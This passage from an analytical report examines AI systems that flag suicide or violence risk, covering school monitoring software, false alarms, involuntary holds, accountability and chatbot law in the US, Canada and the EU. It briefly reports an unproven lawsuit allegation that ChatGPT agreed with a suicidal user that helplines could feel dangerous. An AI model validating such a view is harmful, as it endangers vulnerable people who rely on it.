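Gaggle is not among the six, which conflicts with Bryan and Lurye's account, but its website may just not mention its reviewers. Without reviewers, a school's own staff have to sort through everything the software flags.

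O'Daffer and colleagues also point out that this monitoring affects poorer pupils most. A pupil whose only computer belongs to the school will use it for private messages and searches that other pupils keep on their own devices.

### What the alerts led to

The table combines Bryan and Lurye's figures for Vancouver and Owasso with figures for Lawrence and Polk County from Lurye's *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (2025).

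| District | Alerts | What followed | What the figures leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | More than 1,200 in ten months | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 about homework | How many of the rest concerned a child in danger |
| Polk County, Florida | Nearly 500 in four years | 72 involuntary examinations | What the examinations found, and what happened after the other alerts |
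| Vancouver, Washington | About 2,200 pupils flagged in a year | A counsellor said the district called parents at once in about half of cases | How many alerts were false alarms |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | Close to 1,000 in a school year, 281 of them about suicide | Not reported | Everything after the alert |

Removing the non-issues leaves about 400 alerts in Lawrence. These covered every kind of problem Gaggle looks for, including nudity, so the share that officials took seriously is not the positive predictive value for suicide risk. Officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, but Lurye does not report the period. If there were 50 in those ten months, about 4 percent of all alerts, including the non-issues, involved one.

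"Non-issue" is also an official's judgment, so the district could have counted a missed case as a false alarm if a suicidal pupil denied it to a counsellor. Many non-issues were plainly harmless, though. Gaggle flagged one pupil for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Staff questioned a photography class about supposed nudity in pictures that had already disappeared from the pupils' accounts, and some pupils used their own copies to show that the software was wrong. The district later changed its settings to reduce false alarms, so its current figures may be better.

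In Polk County, about one alert in seven ended in an examination under the Baker Act, a Florida law that lets authorities require one for people who pose a risk to themselves or others. The alerts may have been unusually accurate, or officials may have been unusually quick to use the law. The count may also cover only the more serious alerts, because it comes from the district's school safety programme. Polk recorded about one alert a year for every 800 of its more than 100,000 pupils, while Vancouver's software flagged one pupil in ten in a single year. If milder alerts in Polk went straight to schools, far fewer than one in seven of all its alerts led to an examination.

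Dealing with alerts also takes staff time. If Vancouver's staff spent half an hour on each of the 2,200 pupils, they spent 1,100 hours in a year, more than half of a full-time job. Gaggle costs the district about $109,000 a year, roughly as much as another counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024; first published by RAND in 2023), told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in a school that has too few counsellors.

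Some staff find even false alarms useful. A counsellor at a Vancouver high school said alerts gave her a chance to meet pupils she didn't know. When a false alarm leads only to a friendly conversation, that benefit could well outweigh the embarrassment.

### An arrest over a joke

In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican in a chat on their school accounts. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied that they would kill all the Mexicans that day. Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her before the morning was over.

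According to her mother and the family's lawsuit, she was interrogated and strip-searched, spent the night in a cell, and could not speak to her parents until the next day. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and ordered a psychological evaluation. Two years later she was still terrified of meeting one of the officers. The school district did not comment, so most of the public account comes from the family.

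Tennessee had recently passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so a counsellor who recognised the message as a joke would have had little freedom to treat it as one. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the software as intended, to find early warning signs and intervene before the police became involved.

Lurye describes a similar arrest of a girl after Snapchat's own software detected a joke about school shootings, but gives no count of such cases. The Tennessee arrest therefore shows how much harm one alert can do, but is little evidence of how often such harm occurs.

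### When a borderline case ends in hospital

An involuntary hold is meant to prevent the death of someone in danger, but it does serious harm to someone who never was. In *A Danger to Self and Others*, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) tested whether involuntary hospitalisation makes people safer in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which also runs the child-welfare hotline described earlier. They call their findings preliminary, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published the study as a working paper.

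In Pennsylvania, a relative, doctor or police officer can start the process of bringing someone to an emergency department for evaluation. A physician there who decides that the person is dangerous because of mental illness can hold them in hospital for up to five days, and a court can extend the stay.

The researchers compared physicians with one another, because physicians try to hospitalise the people at greatest risk, which would make a comparison of hospitalised patients with those sent home misleading. Within a shift, whichever physician is free takes the next urgent case, so the assignment of patients to physicians is close to random. Physicians near the lenient end of the range hospitalised 64 percent of their patients, and those near the strict end hospitalised 93 percent.

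Suppose a lenient and a strict physician each see 1,000 similar patients. The strict one hospitalises 930 and the lenient one 640. If three more of the strict physician's patients die, the 290 extra hospitalisations are the likely explanation, because the two physicians would have made the same decision about everyone else:

effect of hospitalisation = extra deaths / extra hospitalisations = 3 / 290 ≈ 1 percentage point

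The study applied this method to 16,630 first-time evaluations of adults under 65, done by 424 physicians at 14 hospitals between 2014 and 2023. The results apply only to borderline patients, whom some physicians would hospitalise and others would send home. The researchers estimate that these were about 43 percent of the patients.

| Borderline patients, within three months | Sent home | Hospitalised |
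|---|---|---|
| Died by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Charged with a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |

For every 1,000 borderline patients hospitalised, about 10 more died by suicide or overdose and 26 more faced a violent-crime charge than if physicians had sent them home. The study counts suicides and overdoses together, so it does not show that suicides alone increased. A charge also does not prove that a patient was violent. Among patients whom the police had referred, hospitalisation had no effect on violent-crime charges, possibly because officers arrested some of those who were sent home.

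A hold may cause this harm by disrupting a person's life. Earnings fell by about 19 percent in the quarter after the evaluation, and homeless shelter use rose among people who had not recently used one. Hospitalisation did not clearly increase the use of outpatient care afterwards. The fall in earnings was not statistically significant among people held for five days or less, so lost work may not explain the harm to them.

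In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, the writer Freddie deBoer doubts that patients reach physicians at random and that physicians affect patients only by deciding whether to hospitalise them. Welle replied in Aftab's *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report* that the study's claim of randomness applies only to first evaluations within a shift. Patients' recorded characteristics did not predict how strict their physician was, which supports that claim.

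DeBoer's other objection is harder to rule out. A lenient physician might also be better at calming patients or planning their care at home, which would make hospitalisation look worse than it is. Other doctors treat patients on the psychiatric ward, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it for those who go home.

Borderline cases matter most when a service decides how readily to raise alerts. A man whose wife has found him with a gun and a note will probably reach a hospital whatever threshold a chat company uses. Lowering the threshold mostly adds people for whom the evidence is weaker, and physicians are more likely to disagree about them. If the results from Allegheny County apply to these people, sending them to a hospital that holds them could increase the risk it is meant to reduce. The benefit term in the threshold formula would then be negative on average.

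Physicians can still send such people home, but may be reluctant to. MindSite News' *In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good* (2025) reports that risk aversion and fear of liability often drive these judgement calls. One doctor told Welle that he rarely felt certain of his decision.

The study does not show that holds harm people in clear danger. It also can't show what the examinations did to pupils in Polk County, because it included nobody under 18 and practice varies so much between places. According to Welle, Florida commits more than 900 people per 100,000 a year, compared with 307 in Allegheny County. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic. That account is anecdotal, but it is a reason to measure the effect on children.

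### People who stop confiding

The evidence that monitoring makes pupils less willing to confide comes from individual accounts. When Zoe Reiland, a pupil in Owasso, learned about Gaggle, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. A counsellor in Vancouver said Gaggle was good at catching signs of suicide and self-harm, but that pupils found a workaround once they knew it was flagging them. If the pupils who most need privacy are the first to avoid monitoring, alerts could fall without anyone being safer.

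In Durham, North Carolina, a teacher promised pupils that an assignment about mental health would be confidential, without knowing that the school was trying out Gaggle. The software then alerted officials to something private a pupil had written. An advocate also told the school board that a self-harm alert had revealed a pupil's sexuality or gender identity to an unsupportive family. Most staff surveyed found the software helpful, but the board voted in 2023 to stop using it.

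Monitoring can expose pupils in other ways. Vancouver accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted documents. At least six of them may have revealed to school officials that a pupil was gay, transgender or questioning their gender. Anyone with a link could open the screenshots without a password. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours, but leaves the links open until then so that staff can respond quickly to alerts at night. According to an essay in Time, outsiders cannot easily check whether such software flags some groups of pupils unfairly, because vendors do not explain how it generates alerts.

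Monitoring could lose its benefit if it made enough pupils stop telling adults that they were at risk. In an invented example, 100 pupils are at risk and 40 of them would normally tell an adult. If the software finds a quarter of the other 60, adults learn about 55 pupils. If monitoring made half of the 40 stop telling adults, and the software found a quarter of them too, adults would learn about only 40 pupils, the same number as without monitoring. If the software finds only a tenth of the pupils who don't tell anyone, the benefit would disappear once about one in six of the 40 stopped. Districts would need to measure what share of these pupils the software finds and how many pupils stop telling adults because of monitoring. The records from these four districts contain neither figure.

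Coercion may have a similar effect on adults. Emanuel and colleagues cite research in which patients who felt their hospitalisation was coercive were more likely to attempt suicide later. Patients who were already more unwell may also have felt more coerced, so this does not prove that coercion caused the attempts. In the poll cited earlier, many Americans feared that 988 would send the police. That fear could also keep people from calling, but the poll did not measure how many did not call because of it.

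### Missed cases

Missed cases are harder to find in school records, because a record usually starts with an alert. The number of alerts reveals little, and Owasso is the clearest example. Nex Benedict, a nonbinary teenager at Owasso High School, died by suicide in 2024 after relentless bullying. That school year, the district received 168 Gaggle alerts about harassment, in addition to the 281 about suicide. Bryan and Lurye do not mention any alert about Nex.

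The US Department of Education later found that the district had shown "deliberate indifference" to sexual harassment, mostly homophobic bullying, that some families had reported directly to the school. More sensitive software might have added another alert, but it would not have made officials act on reports they already had.

In the Sophie Cotton and Tumbler Ridge cases, too, people had noticed warning signs and wanted the police to act. Lowering the alert threshold can't help when people already know about the danger but cannot or will not respond.

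When nobody has noticed that a pupil is at risk, however, a missed case can do far more harm than a false alarm. A death at 15 takes away about 65 years of life, or nearly 24,000 days. If a false alarm is as bad for a pupil as losing a day of life, which seems a lot for an awkward talk with a counsellor, preventing one death would make up for nearly 24,000 false alarms. Lawrence had about 800 non-issues in ten months, so it would take about 25 years to reach that number. On these assumptions, the software would do more good than harm if it prevented one death in that time. A Lawrence school board member made a similar argument when she defended Gaggle as a trade "for the greater good".

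The result depends on what a false alarm leads to. If every hour of an eight-week house arrest (1,344 hours) counts as lost, preventing one death offsets only about 420 such cases. The calculation also leaves out pupils whom the software never flags. Vancouver has about 22,000 pupils. If the worry or lost privacy from monitoring were as bad for each of them as losing one hour a year, the total would equal more than 900 one-day false alarms a year.

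### Why rescues are hard to prove

Some rescues are well documented, such as the one in Meerut. In the Highline district near Seattle, a pupil who may have been trafficked wrote messages on a monitored account because they knew that staff would read them. The former superintendent described this as the pupil's way of asking for help. Monitoring may make it easier for some pupils to confide.

Most claimed rescues are less clear. If a pupil writes about suicide, talks to a counsellor and is alive a year later, the pupil would probably have survived without the conversation, because most people who voice suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide. The conversation may still have saved the pupil's life, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

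According to the digital rights group EFF, Gaggle told districts that it had saved 5,790 pupils' lives between 2018 and 2023, or about 1,000 a year, based on measures it designed itself. At the suicide rate for the whole US population, about 14 per 100,000, there would be 840 suicides a year among Gaggle's six million pupils, and the rate for schoolchildren is lower. Gaggle's figure is therefore higher than the number of suicides expected among all its pupils. It may include other kinds of danger, but it probably counts mostly pupils who seemed to be at serious risk, many of whom would have lived without an alert.

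The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports claims that GoGuardian's Beacon software is associated with a 26 percent lower youth suicide rate, and that student suicides in Neosho, Missouri, fell to zero. Districts that buy the software may differ from others or hire counsellors at the same time. A fall to zero in one district can also happen by chance. A district with 5,000 pupils and a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 a year would average one death every two years and have none in about 61 percent of years. A district that buys software after an unusually bad year will probably see an improvement whether or not the software works.

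Independent research has not filled the gap. Bryan and Lurye report that the RAND study found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks. EFF says the same study shows that monitoring may do more harm than good, a stronger claim than RAND's own. According to K-12 Dive, RAND advised districts to consult their communities and tell families about the monitoring. Two years after the RAND study, O'Daffer and colleagues still reported little research on whether these products improve outcomes for pupils.

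### What a fair trial would compare

A trial could randomly assign schools to use monitoring software, spend the same money on counsellors, or carry on as before. The counsellor group is needed to show whether the software is the better use of the money. If districts refused to leave any school without monitoring, the schools could instead adopt it in a random order.

Researchers would have to follow every pupil, including those the software never flags, and take their main outcomes from hospital and death records. If they counted alerts instead, the monitored schools would seem to have more suicidal pupils simply because someone was looking for them. They should also count arrests and involuntary holds, and ask pupils in anonymous surveys whether they would tell an adult about suicidal thoughts.

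To detect a 20 percent fall in a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, a trial would need to follow about 3.5 million pupils in each of two groups for a year. Self-harm treated in hospital is more common. If it affected 0.5 percent of pupils a year, the trial would need about 71,000 pupils in each group to detect a 20 percent fall. Both figures assume the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. The groups would have to be larger because pupils in the same school tend to have similar outcomes.

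The method used in Allegheny County offers a cheaper way to study borderline alerts. When alerts go to whichever reviewer is free, whether a pupil gets a strict or a lenient reviewer is close to chance. A vendor could compare what later happened to each reviewer's pupils to estimate the effect of passing on an alert that other reviewers would have dismissed. No pupil would lose protection, since the reviewers would work as they do now. But the vendor would need to link its alerts to hospital, court and death records, as Allegheny County did, and families might reasonably object to a private company having that information. A university or public agency could link the records instead and give the vendor only the totals.

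## Who is accountable when an alert causes harm

Suppose the woman who posted at 2:10 a.m. had only been quoting a song, and the officers sent to her home had broken down her door and injured her. Everyone involved could blame someone else. The developer built the model that scored her post but did not decide which score should bring the police. The social network set that threshold but relied on the developer's account of what the score meant. The reviewer saw the post because the software had flagged it, the dispatcher relied on the reviewer, and the officers relied on the dispatcher. Probably none of them could tell the woman why her post had scored so highly.

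Each of them might also have acted reasonably. Courts usually award damages against a person or organisation that failed in a duty, so an injury that results from several small, defensible mistakes may leave nobody liable. The same problem arises if the reviewer dismisses the post and the woman dies.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve was stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because a control-room light had gone out. The light showed only that the system had sent the valve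 the signal to close. Much of the blame afterwards fell on the operators.

A crisis reviewer is in a similar position. In the worked example, a reviewer who reads for 30 hours a week and spends five minutes on each alert reviews 360 alerts a week, of which about 43 are true. A reviewer who keeps 90 percent of the true alerts still wrongly dismisses about four a week, or roughly 200 a year. At the American suicide rate, the service's 31 reviewers together could dismiss alerts for up to 13 people a year who die within the week. This is an upper limit because it assumes that everyone who dies had told the chatbot about a plan.

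Managers chose the threshold and the five-minute limit, but the file on each of those deaths would contain a worrying message and the name of the reviewer who dismissed it. This would be true even if every reviewer worked as accurately as the service had planned. An investigator would not find in that file the many similar messages that the same reviewer dismissed without harm.

Reviewers can still be at fault. When a reviewer has dismissed an alert, an investigator could show the same screen to several other trained reviewers, with the same time limit and no hint of what happened later. If most of them also dismiss the alert, the service's design is the more likely cause. If nearly all of them pass it on, the first reviewer bears some responsibility.

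In the cases described so far, blame has mostly fallen on organisations. The vendors in the Baltimore County and Tennessee cases defended their software, so their customers took the blame, whereas Elish expects an individual to take it. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, by contrast, are suing the developer and its chief executive.

### What American law lets a company disclose

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's messages from revealing their contents. But a company may give messages to a government agency if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. "Any person" includes the user, so the exception covers suicide as well as threats to others.

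The exception permits disclosure but does not require it, so a company that stays silent is fairly safe under the Act. A company that reports someone by mistake is also fairly safe, because the Act gives it a complete defence if it relied in good faith on what the Act authorises.

The Act counts only American agencies as government agencies, which may be why OpenAI took the Brazilian farmer's case to the FBI. The emergency exception also does not cover telling a relative, so a company needs another basis for that, such as the user's consent. Trusted Contact obtains that consent by having the user name the contact in advance.

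It is not settled whether the Act applies to chatbot conversations, since it was written with email and stored files in mind. OpenAI relied on it in the Tumbler Ridge litigation as a reason to keep the attacker's chats sealed. The judge rejected that argument in December 2026, but a ruling about court records does not necessarily decide when a company may call the police.

### The duty to protect and whether it reaches AI companies

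American law does not generally require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who detained Poddar, decided he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later.

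The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient seriously endangers someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This could mean warning the intended victim, telling the police or taking other steps. California later passed a statute limiting therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

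The husband of one of the Tumbler Ridge victims invoked this duty in October 2026. According to Infobae, OpenAI replied in November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) also reports that the company argued the therapists' standard should not apply to it.

Supporters of extending the duty argue that what the company knew and could do matters more than a licence. OpenAI's staff had read the messages and discussed whether they showed real danger, and calling the police would have been a small burden on the company. Many people also tell a chatbot things they would otherwise tell only a therapist.

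The argument against giving chat companies the same duty to report as therapists is that a therapist knows each patient, can ask questions, and works to professional standards that a court can apply. A chat company has hundreds of millions of users and sees only what they type. If it had to report everyone a careful therapist might have worried about, it could send the police an enormous number of false alarms.

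Extending *Tarasoff* might not decide the case. OpenAI says the attacker never mentioned the school. If that is true and she named no other target, there was no identifiable victim, so a licensed California therapist who had heard the same things might not have been liable.

*Tarasoff* concerns danger to other people, so it is a poor fit for self-harm. A closer precedent is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the parents of a young man who killed himself sued the church whose pastors had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to refer him to a professional. A chat company could argue that it is even less like a therapist than a pastor is.

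These limits apply mainly to claims that a company failed to prevent a danger it did not create. A company that makes a danger worse is easier to sue. Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* describes a lawsuit by Kristie Carrier, whose daughter Alice died by suicide in Montreal in July 2025. Carrier alleges that ChatGPT first told Alice to seek help but later agreed with her that helplines could "feel downright dangerous". No court has tested her allegations. She wants the court to order independent safety audits and "hard stops" in conversations about self-harm.

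### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

By November 2026, OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits in a California federal court over the attack. The plaintiffs include victims' relatives, survivors, the local school district and the province of British Columbia, which accuses the company of negligence for not alerting the police. One family also accuses OpenAI of "aiding and abetting a mass shooting", according to Newsday, and asks the court to order the company to keep out users whose accounts it has closed for violent misuse.

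Other suits concern who made the decision and why. In OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, another executive, was involved in the original decision, and says politics and public relations played no part.

In April, Altman had written to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, but OpenAI denies that the law required it to. In September, it filed dozens of motions to dismiss, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, and asked the court to let the cases be tried in British Columbia instead. In November, it asked the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, to dismiss all 41 cases.

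Besides denying a duty to warn, OpenAI argues that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's conversations and that ChatGPT is a changing online service rather than a "product". Whether it is a product matters because product liability law can hold a maker responsible for a defective design even if nobody there was careless.

On 3 December, Corley refused to seal most of the attacker's conversations. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she allowed the parties to black out only practical instructions for making weapons and one person's name. The plaintiffs' complaints were due to become public on 8 December with only those redactions. No Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy. The parties still had to agree on what to remove from the full chat records, which run to more than 4,000 pages.

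Corley also wrote in the order that a central question in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor and had mental health problems. If the plaintiffs win on that question, the court could hold OpenAI liable for what its chatbot wrote without ruling on whether the company's reviewers should have called the police. At the time of the order, Corley had not ruled on the motion to dismiss, and a hearing on moving the cases to Canada was due on 17 December.

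OpenAI has made similar arguments about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court in Florida that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In late November it also asked the court to dismiss the plaintiffs' amended claims, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

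If a court ruled that companies have a duty to warn, they would risk a lawsuit for every missed case that ended in a death, while the federal defence would still protect them when they reported someone in good faith. Their lawyers would then advise a low threshold for reporting, and people who had done nothing wrong would get most of the extra police visits.

### State laws on suicide protocols

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, was one of the first laws to require chatbot companies to plan for suicidal users. It covers "companion" chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. According to *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of a later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an operator must have a protocol to stop the chatbot producing suicidal content, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis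 service, and publish details of the protocol. From July 2027 it must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Other states soon followed. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, counted 16 states that had passed some kind of chatbot law by the end of July 2026.

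These laws leave several important matters open:

- **Who is at risk.** Hanson points out that they use terms such as "suicidal ideation" without defining them. Oregon's law also covers "intent" to self-harm, which software may have to infer from indirect signs.
- **How to detect it.** Several require "evidence-based methods" without naming any. Connecticut instead calls for "clinical best practices and expertise" in responding, which could be just as hard to interpret.
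- **When to stop talking.** None sets a threshold for ending a conversation.
- **Which chatbots count.** The law firm Osler notes that New York and Oregon cover systems "designed" to simulate a lasting relationship, whereas California and Washington look at what a system can do. A general assistant might fall under one state's law and not another's.

An inference that someone is suicidal can count as protected health data in states such as Washington and Connecticut, so one law may require a company to produce sensitive information that privacy law restricts.

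SB 243 requires nothing of a company after the referral. A company can comply by showing a helpline number, without anyone reading the conversation, and the law sets no standard for calling the police. A user who suffered a needless welfare check would find it hard to sue under SB 243, because the company's call to the police would not violate the statute.

The reports will not reveal much about mistakes either. According to Hanson, most of these laws require companies to report or publish the total number of referrals. If the service in the worked example showed a helpline number after every alert, it would report 11,335 referrals a week without showing that 9,985 of them were false alarms.

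AB 1988, which California's legislature was considering in April 2026, would add a human reviewer. As introduced, the bill would make the chatbot warn a user after one credible expression of intent to harm themselves or others. A second such expression within 72 hours would pause the conversation until a person had reviewed it in context, chosen a response and recorded the reasons for it. That record would help an investigator later. But the bill set no time limit for the review, so a user who had come to rely on the chatbot could wait for hours while it displayed only a crisis message.

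### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge attack. Section 51 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or to cause death or serious injury. The chatbot would also have to direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is open at that moment and lets them reach a human. Cabinet could add further measures by regulation.

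Any expression of a suicidal thought would be enough to prompt an interruption. Such a low threshold may suit a response that does little harm, but crisis services would have to be ready for the people sent to them.

The chatbot provisions would require a company to tell a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, what criteria and processes it uses, "if any", to decide whether to notify the police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. The company would also have to report how many notifications it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The provisions do not require companies to report anyone to the police, and the words "if any" would allow a company to comply by stating that it had no criteria.

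This duty, in the bill's section on police notifications, covers only danger to other people. In Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation to make social media services* (2026), however, the government said chatbot companies would have to be open about their reporting thresholds when users intend to harm "themselves or another person". A company would have to describe its crisis measures for suicidal users in general terms, but would not have to disclose its criteria for sending police to them.

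The public would also see less than the regulator. A company must omit from the published version the circumstances of police notifications and any other details that could prejudice a criminal investigation. Outsiders would need those details to judge whether the criteria were sensible.

According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, the Commission would issue guidelines on when to notify the national police about possible violence against others. A judge might treat those guidelines as evidence of what a careful company would do. Robert Diab, a law professor, said in CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) that the bill's new legal duties would make cases against AI companies easier to argue.

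Constitutional limits on the state may matter more as the state does more to shape these reports. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's statement on the bill, lists liberty and protection against unreasonable search among the rights that the measures engage. A company that chooses to report a user is a private body, but a court might view the report differently if a state regulator had told the company when to make it.

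The bill is not yet law. According to *‘Waiting too long’* (Griffin, 2026), the House of Commons was due to start its second-reading debate in the last week of October, so most of the parliamentary process lay ahead. Narcity reports that setting up the regulator would take about 18 months after that.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which Annex III of the Act lists by use. The list includes software that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, sets priorities among them, dispatches police, firefighters or medical help, or triages emergency patients. The Copenhagen cardiac arrest software seems to fit this description. A separate heading covers police software that assesses someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, as VioGén does.

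The Act's emergency heading probably doesn't cover a chat company's suicide classifier. The classifier scores private messages and sends them to the company's own staff, so there is no emergency call until a reviewer makes one. The Act could therefore regulate the dispatcher's software closely while leaving out the classifier that led to the call.

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This answers Elish's problem better than a rule that only requires a reviewer, because a company that gave its staff 30 seconds per alert would struggle to show that they had enough support.

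Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of most Annex III systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. If they believe the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A dispatcher's employer might have to explain that the software raised the call's priority and that a supervisor sent the police because of it, which is much easier than explaining how a neural network reached its score.

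The EU has delayed the duties for systems on the Annex III list until 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on the same list, so it is unlikely to help many people before then.

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised directive on product liability. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm and treats software as a product. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product under American law. A court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology's complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Claimants would still have to show that they suffered a kind of harm the directive covers.

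### When a reviewer leaves the decision automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Showing someone a helpline banner would probably not count as significant, but sending police to their home probably would. A separate directive covers decisions that the police themselves make.

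Under guidelines from European data protection regulators, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone just click "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the law would leave the applicant unprotected, because the bank could not explain a score it had not produced and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

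The woman in the opening example faces the same gap. The judgment concerned a contract, so a court would have to decide whether the judgment's reasoning also applies to crisis alerts. If it does, a vendor whose score nearly always led a school to call the police could not avoid responsibility by saying that the school chose to call.

How much a service relies on the score depends on what its reviewers do. In the worked example, the careful reviewer dismisses 85 percent of alerts, so a high score usually leads to no action and the reviewer is clearly making the decision. Suppose another reviewer passes 97 percent of true alerts and 95 percent of false ones. A high score then nearly always leads to action, and the share of alerts that are true barely rises, from 11.9 percent before review to 12.1 percent after. A court could reasonably treat the software as having made the decision, even though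 a person approved each alert that was acted on.

However, a reviewer who frequently overrules the software is not necessarily using judgement. Someone who dismissed half of all alerts at random might satisfy a legal test of human involvement without protecting anyone. A better measure is the percentage of true alerts that a reviewer passes minus the percentage of false alerts they pass. The difference is 85 percentage points for the careful reviewer, 2 for the one who passes nearly everything and zero for the one who decides at random.

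A system that acts unless somebody stops it raises the same issue, because the decision is fully automated whenever nobody opens the alert in time. The choice not to flag someone is also automated, but a court probably would not treat the absence of an alert as a "decision" about that person.

The GDPR also lets people ask about the logic behind an automated decision. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used their data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the outcome might help.

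The company also could not refuse just by calling its method a trade secret. It had to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would weigh secrecy against the customer's rights. Applied to an alert, the ruling could entitle someone to learn that one message about pills had raised their score above the threshold, but not if nobody can work out what raised it.

### What would close the gap

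Existing laws already contain parts of a solution, but they apply to different organisations and countries.

| Measure | What a law already requires | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A log of what the reviewer saw | American schools that release education records in an emergency must record the threat and who received the records | No similar duty in the Stored Communications Act or SB 243; the AI Act's logging rules start in December 2027 |
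| Notice to the person afterwards | Canada's private-sector privacy law requires written notice after certain emergency disclosures | The US emergency exception requires none |
| A way to correct the record | The GDPR gives a right to correct inaccurate data; American patients and parents can ask hospitals and schools for changes | A correction may not reach everyone who has a copy |
| Published error rates and outcomes | None of the laws discussed here | SB 243's reports will be annual and need not give error rates; C-34 would add counts of police notifications |
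| Independent review of deaths | Coroners in England and Wales must investigate suspected suicides and report risks of future deaths | They have no specific duty to look for a dismissed alert |

A useful log would include the alert's score and the threshold at the time, the messages the reviewer opened, how long the review took, the reason for the decision and the exact words passed to the dispatcher. An investigator could then tell whether the reviewer ignored a suicide plan or never saw it. Such logs would contain some of the most private things people write, so a service should delete them after a fixed period unless there is a complaint or a death.

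Notice raises a safety problem, because telling a man that the police know about his threats could endanger the person he threatened. In its policy on government requests for user data, OpenAI (2026) promises to tell users before it complies, but it may withhold or delay notice in emergencies. It makes no such promise about referrals it starts itself. The company could apply the same rule to those referrals and set a deadline for either telling the person or justifying a further delay to someone independent. Even under the Canadian duty, a company that reports a suspected crime may be able to use a different exception that does not require notice.

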